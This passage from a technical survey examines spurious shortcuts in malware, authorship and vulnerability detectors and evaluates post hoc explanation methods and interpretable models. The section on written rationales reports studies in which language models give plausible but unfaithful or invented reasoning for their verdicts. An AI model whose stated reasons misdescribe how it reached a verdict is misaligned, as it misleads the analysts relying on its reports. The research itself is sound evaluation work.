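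Commercial products had the same weakness. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious programs per packer to VirusTotal and examined the results from six products that relied on machine learning and static features. The false-positive rates ranged from 67% to 92%. For every product and packer, the detection rate was within two percentage points of the false-positive rate, so the products flagged packed benign programs about as often as packed malware. They might do better in normal use, because a commercial program may have a valid signature or a known history that a copy repacked in a laboratory lacks. Other researchers reported in 2019 that one commercial scanner gave too much weight to features typical of computer games when classifying files as benign.

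These false alarms can end up in the training data of later detectors. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 with Themida, and 564 of them were each flagged by more than ten products on VirusTotal. Under EMBER2024's threshold of five unrelated products, most of these harmless programs would probably count as malware. Waiting 90 days for the verdicts to settle helps with new threats but not with an error that many products share. A detector trained on such labels would learn to treat packing as malicious, and its mistakes would count as correct detections on a test set labelled the same way.

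### File headers in MalConv

MalConv reads raw bytes, so it has no feature list for an analyst to inspect. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) used an attribution method, which divides a model's score among its inputs, to see which bytes influenced the model's score. They applied it to the version that Anderson and Roth had trained, which reads only the first megabyte of a file.

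Every Windows program begins with a header left over from DOS, the system that preceded Windows. Windows uses only two values in this header, the file-type marker and the location of the main header. The other bytes don't affect how the program runs and are much the same in benign and malicious files. MalConv nevertheless counted some of them towards "malicious" and others towards "benign".

The main headers contributed more to the score than any other part of the program. Demetrio and colleagues conclude in their summary that MalConv learned nothing meaningful from the code and data sections, but their breakdown shows that the code section also had a large influence. The breakdown appears to describe a single malicious program, so it is weak evidence about how MalConv treats files in general.

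Relying on headers is not necessarily a mistake, since the hand-made EMBER features also use them. In the packing experiments, a random forest that used only header fields was more than 90% accurate for every packer. MalConv's weight on unused DOS bytes is harder to defend. An expert would have discarded those bytes, but nobody chose MalConv's features by hand.

### Coding templates and authorship

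Source code also contains accidental clues. Authorship attribution is the attempt to identify who wrote a program from habits such as layout, naming and the use of loops. It could help investigators link pieces of malware to a developer. Researchers often test it on solutions from Google Code Jam, a programming competition in which everyone solves the same problems, so a model cannot tell authors apart by their task.

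Arp and colleagues examined 1,632 files by 204 programmers and found that most of them copied a personal template, including functions they never used, into every file. A model can identify the author from the template and ignore how the rest of the program is written.

Arp and colleagues removed the unused code from the test files and ran two leading attribution methods on them. Accuracy fell by 48% for both. When they also removed the unused code from the training files and retrained the models, accuracy returned to within 6% and 7% of the original figures.

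As with some of the traffic models, retraining showed that the data contained usable signals besides the shortcut. The files held plenty of information about style, but the original model had relied on the templates because they were easier to use. Here, cleaning the data reduced accuracy only slightly and produced a more believable model.

### Tokens and buffer sizes

VulDeePecker is a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in snippets of C and C++ code. One common vulnerability occurs when a program can write past the end of a buffer, a fixed-size block of memory, which may let an attacker take control of the program. Arp and colleagues studied 39,757 snippets from the network's dataset, of which 26% were labelled vulnerable.

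Some buffer sizes appeared almost exclusively in safe snippets. Of 116 buffers with a size of 32, 115 were in safe code, as were 96 of the 100 buffers with a size of 1,024. But a buffer's safety depends on whether the program can write more data into it than it can hold, not on its size alone.

Arp and colleagues then calculated which tokens most influenced each of the network's decisions. A placeholder for a number, often a buffer size, was among the ten most important tokens in 71% of snippets. An opening bracket was among them in 61%, although brackets are common in both classes. Because the placeholder hides the number, the network could not simply have learned that 32 means safe. Arp and colleagues conclude that the network relied on combinations of such tokens.

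The comparison with two simpler models is more convincing than the explanations, which were hard to read. One model was linear and used only sequences of three consecutive tokens, and the other was an ensemble that an automated tool assembled from standard models. The detection rates are for a false-positive rate of 2.9%.

| Model | Parameters | AUC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1.2 million | 0.984 | 81.8% |
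| Linear model | 66,000 | 0.986 | 96.3% |
| Automated ensemble | 850,000 | 0.982 | 89.4% |

The linear model was 18 times smaller and detected far more, much as a simple packet count had outperformed Kitsune. It uses the order of the code only within sequences of three tokens, so it cannot follow a value from where the program reads it to where it overflows a buffer. It still gets 96.3%, so doing well on this dataset does not require that kind of analysis. The two models' AUC values were almost identical, so comparing only those would have hidden the difference in detection.

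Even with this detection rate, the detector would be hard to use in practice. If one snippet in 100 were vulnerable, a 2.9% false-positive rate would mean that only about 25% of flagged snippets were vulnerable.

Arp and colleagues chose the Android, authorship and vulnerability cases as illustrations from fields in which they had published. Their review of 30 papers gives a better idea of how common the problem is. It found spurious correlations in 20% of the papers, although the true share may be higher because the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Sampling bias, which caused the Android shortcut, was at least partly present in 90%.

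### Word counts and missing context

VulDeePecker's preprocessing cuts each snippet to 50 tokens, which sometimes removes the information needed to tell whether the code is vulnerable. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) argue in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* that the usual way of posing the problem can also leave out this information. They found 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection in leading venues between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the detector receives one function and has to decide whether it is vulnerable.

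One of their examples is a function that divides by an argument called num_splits, so the program crashes if that argument is zero. Whether it can be zero depends on the code that calls the function, which may already have checked the value but is not included in the detector's input.

To find out how typical this is, two of the researchers examined 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 each from the datasets BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Only 151 were vulnerable. Many of the others had wrong labels because the datasets' creators labelled as vulnerable every function changed by a security patch, including those the developer had only tidied up. All 151 vulnerabilities depended on something outside the function, usually its arguments or other functions it called. The researchers also examined 90 functions labelled safe, and for 82 of them found a plausible context in which the function would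 be vulnerable.

Published detectors still score well on these datasets. Risse and colleagues trained boosted trees only on how often each word occurs in a function, which took half an hour on a laptop. The first two columns of scores below are theirs. The other two are estimates, calculated from their figures, of the F1 for a detector that flags everything and for a perfect detector that flags only real vulnerabilities but is scored against the faulty labels.

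| Dataset | Best published F1 | Word counts | Flag everything | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The BigVul result is the most damaging. Only 39 of the 100 BigVul functions checked were vulnerable, so a perfect detector would flag about 39% of the functions labelled vulnerable and get an F1 of 2 × 0.39 / 1.39 = 0.56. The sample is small, but even if the true share were 50%, its F1 would be only 0.67. A detector that scores 0.96 must be predicting the labels by some means other than finding vulnerabilities.

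In Devign, by contrast, nearly half of the functions are labelled vulnerable, so flagging every function gives an F1 of 0.65, slightly better than the 0.62 from counting words. The word-count F1 is therefore weak evidence about shortcuts on this dataset. Accuracy is more informative here. Counting words reached 63%, compared with 68% for the best published detector and about 52% for calling every function safe.

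On DiverseVul, counting words was barely better than flagging everything, so the published detector must have learned more than word frequencies. It may still have learned a shortcut, as Risse and colleagues point out, but the result weakens their broader claim that spurious correlations are the only plausible explanation for good scores.

How much the missing context matters is also debatable. Even when a function cannot be judged with certainty, it can look riskier than another, for instance because it copies data without checking the length. A detector that ranks functions for a human reviewer could therefore be useful without determining whether any of them is vulnerable. Showing this would require correct labels and a realistic share of vulnerable code, so it cannot be inferred from the scores above.

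### Language models and confirmation by running the code

Developers have since turned to large language models, which can process much more of a program than one function. However, the functions that Risse and colleagues sampled came from public patches dated between 2010 and 2022, so a training set of public code probably includes many of them, possibly with a report describing the flaw. *OpenAnt* (2026), which presents a system for finding vulnerabilities with a language model, warns that high benchmark accuracy may reflect memorisation for this reason. It also notes that test cases in the OWASP Benchmark, a standard set of test programs, contain artefacts that let a model identify the type of vulnerability without analysing the code.

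These problems need different checks. Testing a model only on vulnerabilities published after its training data ends would prevent it from recalling the patch, just as time-ordered tests keep future malware out of training. It would not remove artefacts from the test programs. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) argues that data leakage and spurious correlations become more serious with language models in general. It also describes problems that older detectors did not have, such as results that depend on the wording of a prompt or change when a provider updates its service.

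Differences in how often models flag code can also distort the comparison. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) argues this about paired benchmarks, which typically put each vulnerable function next to its repaired version. Half of the functions are vulnerable, so a model that flags all of them gets an F1 of 0.67 without distinguishing any vulnerable function from its repaired version. A model that flags fewer functions could score lower even if it distinguished some pairs correctly. Reporting the false-positive rate alongside the detection rate would reveal the difference.

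Distinguishing the pairs is difficult. Risse and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that leading detectors did barely better than random guessing. They also cite a study in which language models gave inconsistent answers and faulty reasons, but that study tested models from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

Running the code avoids much of this problem. Risse and colleagues suggest that a detector should produce a test case that triggers the vulnerability, and *OpenAnt* combines its language model with dynamic testing. An analyst can then check a finding without understanding the model, because an input that makes the real program write past the end of a buffer proves that the vulnerability exists, whether the model found it by analysing the code, matching it to a similar patch in its training data or relying on a suspicious variable name.

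A convincing test has to start from an input that an attacker could control and reach the function through the rest of the program. Calling the function from the earlier example directly with num_splits set to zero will always crash it, but that doesn't show the program is vulnerable if every caller rejects zero first.

Confirmation also reduces false positives much more than it reduces missed vulnerabilities. Suppose a model flags 100 functions, 20 of which are vulnerable, and testing confirms 15. A team that acts only on confirmed findings has 15 sound reports instead of 100 doubtful ones. But the five vulnerabilities that testing failed to trigger remain mixed in with 80 false alarms, because a failed search does not prove that a function is free of vulnerabilities. Any vulnerabilities that the model never flagged also remain hidden. Shortcuts therefore still affect the detection rate,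 because a model that flags functions based on the wrong signs will direct the testing tool to the wrong functions.

Malware scanners benefit less from this approach. Dynamic analysis can reveal what a packer has hidden, but many malicious programs check for an isolated environment and behave harmlessly when they find one. Dynamic analysis is also usually too slow for a scanner that must block files within milliseconds.

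## Explaining a black-box detector after training

A defender who does not want to give up accuracy can keep the black-box detector and add a post hoc explanation. Trustee does this with a surrogate tree that explains the detector's decisions across a whole dataset. Most other methods explain one decision at a time by giving each feature an attribution, a number that is positive if the feature pushed the score towards "malicious" and negative if it pushed the other way. Some methods need only the detector's outputs, so a customer can use them on a commercial product. Others need the detector's parameters, which usually only the vendor has.

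### Fitting a simple model around one file

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs only outputs. To explain the score of item x, it makes many altered copies x̃ᵢ by setting randomly chosen features to zero and runs the detector f on each copy. It then fits a linear model g that minimises

Σᵢ πₓ(x̃ᵢ) (f(x̃ᵢ) − g(x̃ᵢ))²,

where the weight πₓ is larger for copies closer to x. The coefficients of g are the explanation. Many of the copies may not correspond to any possible file, such as a program with imported functions but a size of zero, and a different random draw can give a different explanation.

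Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, argue that the assumptions behind such methods often fail in security. A detector's score may not be close to linear even near x, and features such as neighbouring bytes of code depend on each other. LEMNA therefore fits a weighted mixture of K linear models,

f(x) = Σⱼ πⱼ(βⱼ · x + εⱼ),

where πⱼ is the weight of model j, βⱼ holds its coefficients and εⱼ is random error. A penalty known as the fused lasso discourages large differences between the coefficients of neighbouring features, so a run of adjacent bytes tends to count together. That suits code, but neighbours in a hand-made list such as EMBER2024's may have little to do with each other.

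Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a malware classifier and on a network that finds where functions begin in compiled code. They report that its explanations had much higher fidelity than those of existing methods, and they used the explanations to find and patch errors in the models.

### Shapley values for two features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are features and the payout is the detector's score. With n features in a set N, the value of feature i is

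φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that leaves out i, and v(S) is the detector's output when only the features in S are known. In other words, the method reveals the features one at a time, records how much the output changes when it reveals feature i, and averages this over all possible orders. SHAP is the usual name for explanations of this kind.

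The two invented detectors below use the same two features.

| Signed | Entropy | Score of detector A | Score of detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | low | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| no | low | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| yes | high | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| no | high | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose an analyst wants to explain the score of 0.9 for an unsigned, high-entropy file, and gives unknown features the values of a signed, low-entropy reference file. For detector A, revealing the missing signature first adds 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the score, and revealing it after the entropy adds 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The signature's Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Entropy's is also 0.4, and the two values add up to 0.8, the difference between this file's score and the reference file's.

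For detector B, each feature adds 0.4 in either order, so the explanation is the same as for detector A. But if the malware's author lowers the entropy, the score drops to 0.2 with A and only to 0.5 with B. With a threshold of 0.4, A misses the altered file and B still catches it. Explaining the label instead of the score doesn't distinguish the detectors either, because each feature then gets 0.5 for both, although A requires both signs of malware and B requires only one.

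Scoring the interaction separately would show the difference. Subtracting the two single-feature scores from 0.9 and adding back the reference score gives 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 for A and 0 for B. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) introduces an efficient way to compute such interactions for tree ensembles, but the results can be hard to read because there are so many of them. The 2,568 features of EMBER2024, for example, form about 3.3 million pairs.

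Shapley values also depend on how the method fills in unknown features. Interventional SHAP draws the unknown features' values from background data regardless of the known features, while conditional SHAP averages only over background items that match the known features. Suppose a third detector ignores signatures and outputs 0.9 for high-entropy files and 0.1 for low-entropy files. If half of the background files are signed and low-entropy and half are unsigned and high-entropy, the average score is 0.5.

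For an unsigned, high-entropy file scored by a detector that ignores signatures, interventional SHAP assigns 0 to the signature and 0.4 to entropy. Conditional SHAP assigns 0.2 to each, because every unsigned file in the background data has high entropy, so learning that a file is unsigned raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.9. An analyst looking for shortcuts could wrongly conclude from the conditional values that the detector relies on signatures. Interventional SHAP avoids this mistake, but it has to run the detector on combinations of features that never occur in the background data.

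### Why Tree SHAP is fast when exact attribution is hard

With 2,568 features, the formula has too many subsets to compute directly. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced Tree SHAP, which avoids evaluating each subset separately. As it moves down a tree, it tracks the proportion of subsets that lead to each leaf. The amount of computation grows in proportion to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves in each and D their depth. If 500 trees with 64 leaves each are balanced, they are six tests deep and TLD² is about 1.15 million.

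This result is consistent with the earlier table of explanation problems, which lists Shapley values as #P-hard for an unlimited number of trees even with independent features, because the two results concern different outputs. Bassan and colleagues studied ensembles that vote and return a label, whereas Tree SHAP explains the sum of the trees before any threshold.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that, when features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, apart from a polynomial amount of extra work. For a detector that adds up the outputs of many trees, this makes the total score easier to explain than the label. A program can find the average score by averaging each tree separately, multiplying each leaf's value by the probability of reaching it, and adding the results.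 The average label is the share of inputs whose total score passes the threshold. To find it, a program has to consider combinations of leaves across trees, which also makes verification hard.

Whether Shapley values can feasibly be computed also depends on the assumed distribution of the data. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows which combinations are feasible. In the table, "fast" again means polynomial time, and the last column assumes that features occur together as they do in a given dataset.

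| Output explained | Treatment of unknown features | Independent features | Features as in a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the trees | interventional | fast | fast |
| Sum of the trees | conditional | fast | NP-hard |
| Label | interventional | #P-hard | NP-hard |
| Label | conditional | #P-hard | NP-hard |

The same random forest can therefore be easy or hard to explain, depending on whether it averages the trees' outputs or counts their votes.

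Even the conversion from log-odds to a probability complicates Shapley explanations. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values is #P-hard for logistic regression, which is a linear model followed by that conversion. For boosted trees, Tree SHAP explains the log-odds by default. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (Gravereaux and Islam, 2025) reports that string features contributed +8.26 for one malicious file from EMBER, a value impossible on a probability scale. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises one of 99.75% only to 99.97%. A feature with a large attribution may therefore barely change the score the analyst sees.

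Tree SHAP has two variants. The interventional one was the default when *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) appeared. The path-dependent one estimates conditional values from the training files that followed each branch. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the errors in these estimates to an assumption that the features tested in a tree are independent of the rest. A fast algorithm is unlikely to remove these errors, because the exact conditional values are hard to compute for real datasets. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two variants give different attributions whenever features are correlated, so a published Tree SHAP result means little without the name of the variant.

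### Passing a score back through a network

Layer-wise relevance propagation uses a neural network's parameters. It starts with the output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share, or relevance, among the units that fed into it. Unit i in one layer receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

from the units j in the next layer, where aᵢ is the output of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight between the two units. If a unit with relevance 1 receives 0.6 from one input and 0.4 from another, they get relevances of 0.6 and 0.4. If the second contribution is −0.4 instead, the total is only 0.2 and the relevances become 3 and −2. Some variants prevent such extreme values by counting only positive contributions.

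Integrated gradients is another method that needs the parameters. It measures how sensitive the score is to each feature at many points on a straight line between a reference input and the real one, then adds up the results. Neither method uses random sampling, so repeated runs on the same network give the same explanation.

*False Sense of Security* (2023) compared such methods on four classifiers that recognise domain names generated by malware. The methods are deterministic, so the paper measured stability by how similar their explanations were for networks with different weights. Relevance propagation with positive contributions and the related deep Taylor decomposition were by far the most stable. Integrated gradients had the best fidelity when features were absent but only moderate stability. That moderate stability may not be a fault. If several combinations of features predict the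 same class, two networks can rely on different ones, and faithful explanations should then differ.

### Measuring whether an explanation is any good

An attribution can look sensible and still misdescribe the detector. One way to check is to remove the features it names and measure how far the detector's score falls, which is called comprehensiveness. Another is to keep only those features and measure how far the score falls, which is called sufficiency. A good explanation produces a large drop in the first test and a small drop in the second.

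For detector A, an explanation that named only high entropy would have a high comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. However, keeping only high entropy would also lower the detector's score from 0.9 to 0.2, a loss of 0.7, because the missing signature matters just as much. *PROVEX* (2025) reports corresponding values of 0.82 and 0.15 for explanations of an intrusion detector that examines graphs of system events.

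Such scores need to be compared with the scores of random explanations. *Beyond Fidelity* (2024) tested several explanation methods on four graph-based vulnerability detectors and found that randomly chosen parts of the code scored well on one of two fidelity measures. Random changes barely affected the detectors' predictions, which inflated the scores. The rankings also changed between datasets and between detectors. Tests that remove features have another weakness because, as with the traffic models, the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data.

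*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) proposed criteria for judging explanation methods, including accuracy, completeness, efficiency and robustness. Robustness matters more in security than elsewhere because attackers may craft inputs that corrupt an explanation or slow its computation. For this criterion, Warnecke and colleagues relied on earlier research. They applied six methods to four neural detectors, two for Android malware, one for malicious PDF files and one for vulnerable code. The methods differed significantly, so a defender cannot assume that one popular method will do as well as another. Warnecke and colleagues also criticised LEMNA for treating the network as a black box, which ignores information in its structure.

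Later comparisons mostly favour methods that use the parameters. *SoK* (2022) found that methods such as integrated gradients were effective in three security applications, but that the explanations were hard to act on. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) ran each method with two random seeds and measured the overlap between the two lists of the ten most important features. Methods without random sampling scored 1, meaning the lists were identical. On Windows malware, two of the sampling-based methods scored 0.19 and 0.23, so on average about eight of the ten features changed from one run to the next. The study's main purpose was to promote a competing architecture, but anyone can repeat this test.

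*Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2024) compares SHAP and Trustee directly on deep intrusion detectors, including Kitsune, and gives more reason for caution. It calculates the share of features on a path through Trustee's surrogate tree that SHAP also ranks among the most important. The table shows the results on the Mirai recording. Fidelity is again R², where 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. Stability is the overlap between the top ten features across three runs.

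| Detector | Fidelity of full tree | Fidelity of pruned tree | Agreement | Stability of SHAP | Stability of Trustee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.167 | 0.933 | 0.833 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | about 0 | 0.381 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | about 0 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| HELAD | 0 | 0 | not available | not available | 0.200 |

Kumar and Thing conclude that the two tools conflict for most of the detectors. But the surrogate tree for HorusEye predicted the detector's output less accurately than a constant guess would, so there was little point in comparing it with SHAP. Both tools still gave perfectly stable explanations of HorusEye, which shows that stability is not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the detector.

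Kitsune is the only one of the four with a reasonably faithful pruned tree, but its low agreement score may overstate how much the two explanations conflict. Trustee's tree relied on packet counts and on correlations between packet sizes, while the three features that SHAP ranked highest were all packet counts, grouped by address in different ways. Both explanations therefore point to traffic volume, but the score counts only exact matches between feature names. The reported agreement of 0.167 is also doubtful, because the scores Kumar and Thing give for three groups of packets, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, average 0.37.

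Kumar and Thing's surrogate was also less faithful than the one Jacobs and colleagues had extracted. With three branches, it reached an R² of 0.70, compared with 0.94 in the earlier study of the same detector and recording. They modified the detectors' code to make it work with the tools, which might account for some of the difference.

Some researchers compare explanations with expert opinion instead. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 20,000 groups of alerts from a university's security centre to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones. They compared explanations from LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores each input feature's contribution to a change in output by comparing the network's activity with its activity on a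 reference input. DeepLIFT did best overall, and the explanations largely matched five features the centre's analysts considered important.

A match between an explanation and the analysts' judgment is reassuring about the network but is a poor test of the explanation method. If the network had learned a shortcut, an unfaithful explanation might still match their judgment when a faithful one would not.

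### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Explanations have exposed several shortcuts, including the VPN classifier's use of file headers and MalConv's use of unused DOS bytes. These cases show that explanation methods can work, but not how often they miss a shortcut, because undetected shortcuts go unreported. Researchers have to plant known shortcuts to measure how often the methods miss them.

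Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with images in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the same mark to images it had assigned to other classes and checked that more than 85% switched to the marked class. For comparison, they trained networks that did not rely on the shortcut, for which fewer than 10% switched.

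Three comparisons then showed how an explanation might help or mislead:

- On marked images, does the explanation of the faulty network highlight the mark?
- On unmarked images, do explanations of the faulty and sound networks look alike? If they do, someone who has never seen the mark gets no warning.
- On marked images, does the explanation of a sound network highlight a mark that the network ignores? That would be a false alarm.

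Attribution methods could find a visible tag when the researchers supplied images that contained it. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the explanation and the correct answer ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the methods also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not use it, producing explanations with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 to the same answer. The methods could not reliably identify the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

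The results on unmarked images are harder to interpret. For three of the four attribution methods, the faulty and sound networks' explanations had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' scale. The explanations differed, but a practitioner with only the faulty network has nothing to compare them with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned half the groups about possible shortcuts. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives median ratings.

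| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw highlighted pixels or named concepts were slightly less favourable to the faulty model, but only people who were warned and saw the influence of named concepts clearly rejected it. The named-concept method tests concepts that somebody has chosen in advance, so it cannot suggest a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

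It is unclear how well this applies to security. Many detectors use named features, so an expert may, like Arp and colleagues, recognise play.google.com as a shortcut without having suspected it beforehand. A pattern spread over dozens of timing features is harder to recognise, like the blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues doubt whether their results extend beyond images.

A more promising approach is to use explanations only to suggest shortcuts, then test each one by changing the input. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for text classifiers. A language model examines training texts without their labels and writes candidate patterns as small programs, such as a test for the word "never". The system uses statistical tests to keep only the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrites a text to remove each pattern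 while preserving the text's meaning, and the system checks whether the classifier's prediction shifts.

On a dataset of sentence pairs, the system confirmed nine of ten candidate shortcuts for one network and six for another, so the two networks learned different shortcuts from the same data. It confirmed none for movie-review sentiment. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test security models, where changing a feature without altering the program's behaviour is often harder than rewording a sentence.

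### Written rationales from language models

Language models can give a verdict on a piece of code or an email and explain it in plain English. The explanation is easier to read than a list of attributions, but the model generates it like any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model reached the verdict.

Many evaluations measure only whether the explanation is correct. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), human graders gave explanations by Claude Haiku 4.5 an average of 1.94 out of 2. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) used a language model to compare explanations with descriptions of the real attacks, and average scores ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5. That test covered only activity the models had correctly flagged, so it left out persuasive explanations of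 false alarms, which could waste an analyst's time.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond True or False* that 30.3% of language models' correct verdicts on vulnerable code came with invented or causally wrong reasoning. A benchmark that checks only the label would count all of these verdicts as successes.

Even a correct rationale may be unfaithful. A model might recognise a function from a public patch and describe the flaw accurately, although the description played no part in the verdict. Checking for this requires changing the input. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) identifies which concepts in a question most affect a model's answer and compares them with the concepts named in its explanation. On three models and two sets of questions, it found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. These were general question-answering tasks. The equivalent test for a detector would be to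 rename a suspicious variable whose name the rationale never mentions and see whether the verdict changes.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) made a similar measurement on emails, using Shapley values to compare the words that influenced a model's verdict with those that influenced its explanation. Some models with consistent explanations were poor at detecting phishing, while Wizard 7B was more accurate but less consistent, which shows that accuracy and consistency are separate properties. The models were small by current standards, so their scores may not apply to newer ones.

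A language model can also put the output of an attribution method into words. Gravereaux and Islam trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to do this for EMBER's boosted trees, with the most important feature groups from Tree SHAP included in the prompt. In one published example, the text lists a header feature among those that raised the maliciousness score, then describes the same feature as a possible sign of clean content. The language model introduced this error even though the prompt contained the right information, so an analyst would be safer reading the Tree SHAP values directly.

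The detector in *MARS* (2026) uses written claims to make its decision. A language model lists claims about what it finds in a program and assigns each one a category and a severity. Fixed rules outside the model then compute the malware score from these. An analyst can recalculate the score and see how much each claim contributed, which is impossible with an ordinary rationale. The claims can still be wrong, and another run may produce different ones. The language model also remains a black box, because an analyst can trace how the claims led to the score but not why the model made them.

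## Interpretable models and what they cost in detection

A post hoc explanation can misdescribe the detector. A model that people can read directly avoids this problem, but it may catch less malware or fraud than a black-box model, and researchers disagree about how much less.

### The dispute over accuracy

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI in May 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability. The most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are often the hardest to explain, while decision trees are easy to explain but less accurate. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph they call "notional", so it doesn't plot measurements.

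Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past arrests. On such data, she argues, deep networks and tree ensembles often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. She objects that DARPA's graph of accuracy against interpretability has no units and no data behind it. She also doubts that comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be fair.

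Rudin also objects that such comparisons use a fixed dataset, whereas analysts in practice study a model's results, correct the data and train again. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to much larger improvements, and the most accurate models were small ones with meaningful features.

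Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but her experience was in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. She doubts that keeping a model secret is a good defence against people who game it, because a well-designed score should improve only when the thing it measures does. That argument is weaker for malware, because an attacker can lower a trojan's maliciousness score by signing it with a stolen certificate, which doesn't make it any safer. A defender can also use an interpretable detector without publishing it.

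### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin's technical argument concerns the "Rashomon set", named after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. The set contains every model that performs almost as well as the best one:

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε,

where L is the error on the data, f* is the best model in the class considered and ε is the loss in performance that the user will accept. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that ε can be a fixed amount or a percentage of the best model's error. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

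*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact version of the argument. Suppose every complex model differs from some simple model by a distance of at most δ. If k non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least k simple models. The argument fails if some complex models have no simple model nearby, or if the set is too small to hold even one ball.

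On a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, simple models predicted loan defaults about as accurately as complex ones. With 23 features, boosted trees were 72.3% accurate, an eight-layer neural network 72.2%, logistic regression 73.1% and a single decision tree with seven leaves about 72%. FICO had asked competitors to build a black box and explain it, because the organisers did not expect a readable model to do as well.

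Noise is one reason for such ties. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, show that noisier datasets lead analysts to choose model classes in which a larger share of the models are nearly optimal. Random label errors make a complex model more likely to fit accidents of the training data. When the test results are poor, the analyst switches to simpler models, many of which perform about equally well. Rudin and colleagues add that almost any method works when the categories being predicted are far apart, but acknowledge that the set of nearly optimal models (the Rashomon set) can be extremely small when the labels follow a complicated function without noise.

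These conditions suggest that using a readable model may reduce detection accuracy less for fraud than for malware. Two card payments can look identical when the owner made one and a thief made the other, so the features cannot fully predict the labels. EMBER2024's labels, by contrast, come from antivirus products and exclude unclear files, so a detector trained on them partly learns to imitate those products. Rudin and colleagues expect a trade-off whenever a simple model has to imitate a fixed complex one. This also applies to surrogate trees, so a surrogate's low fidelity does not prove that a readable detector would perform badly on the real labels.

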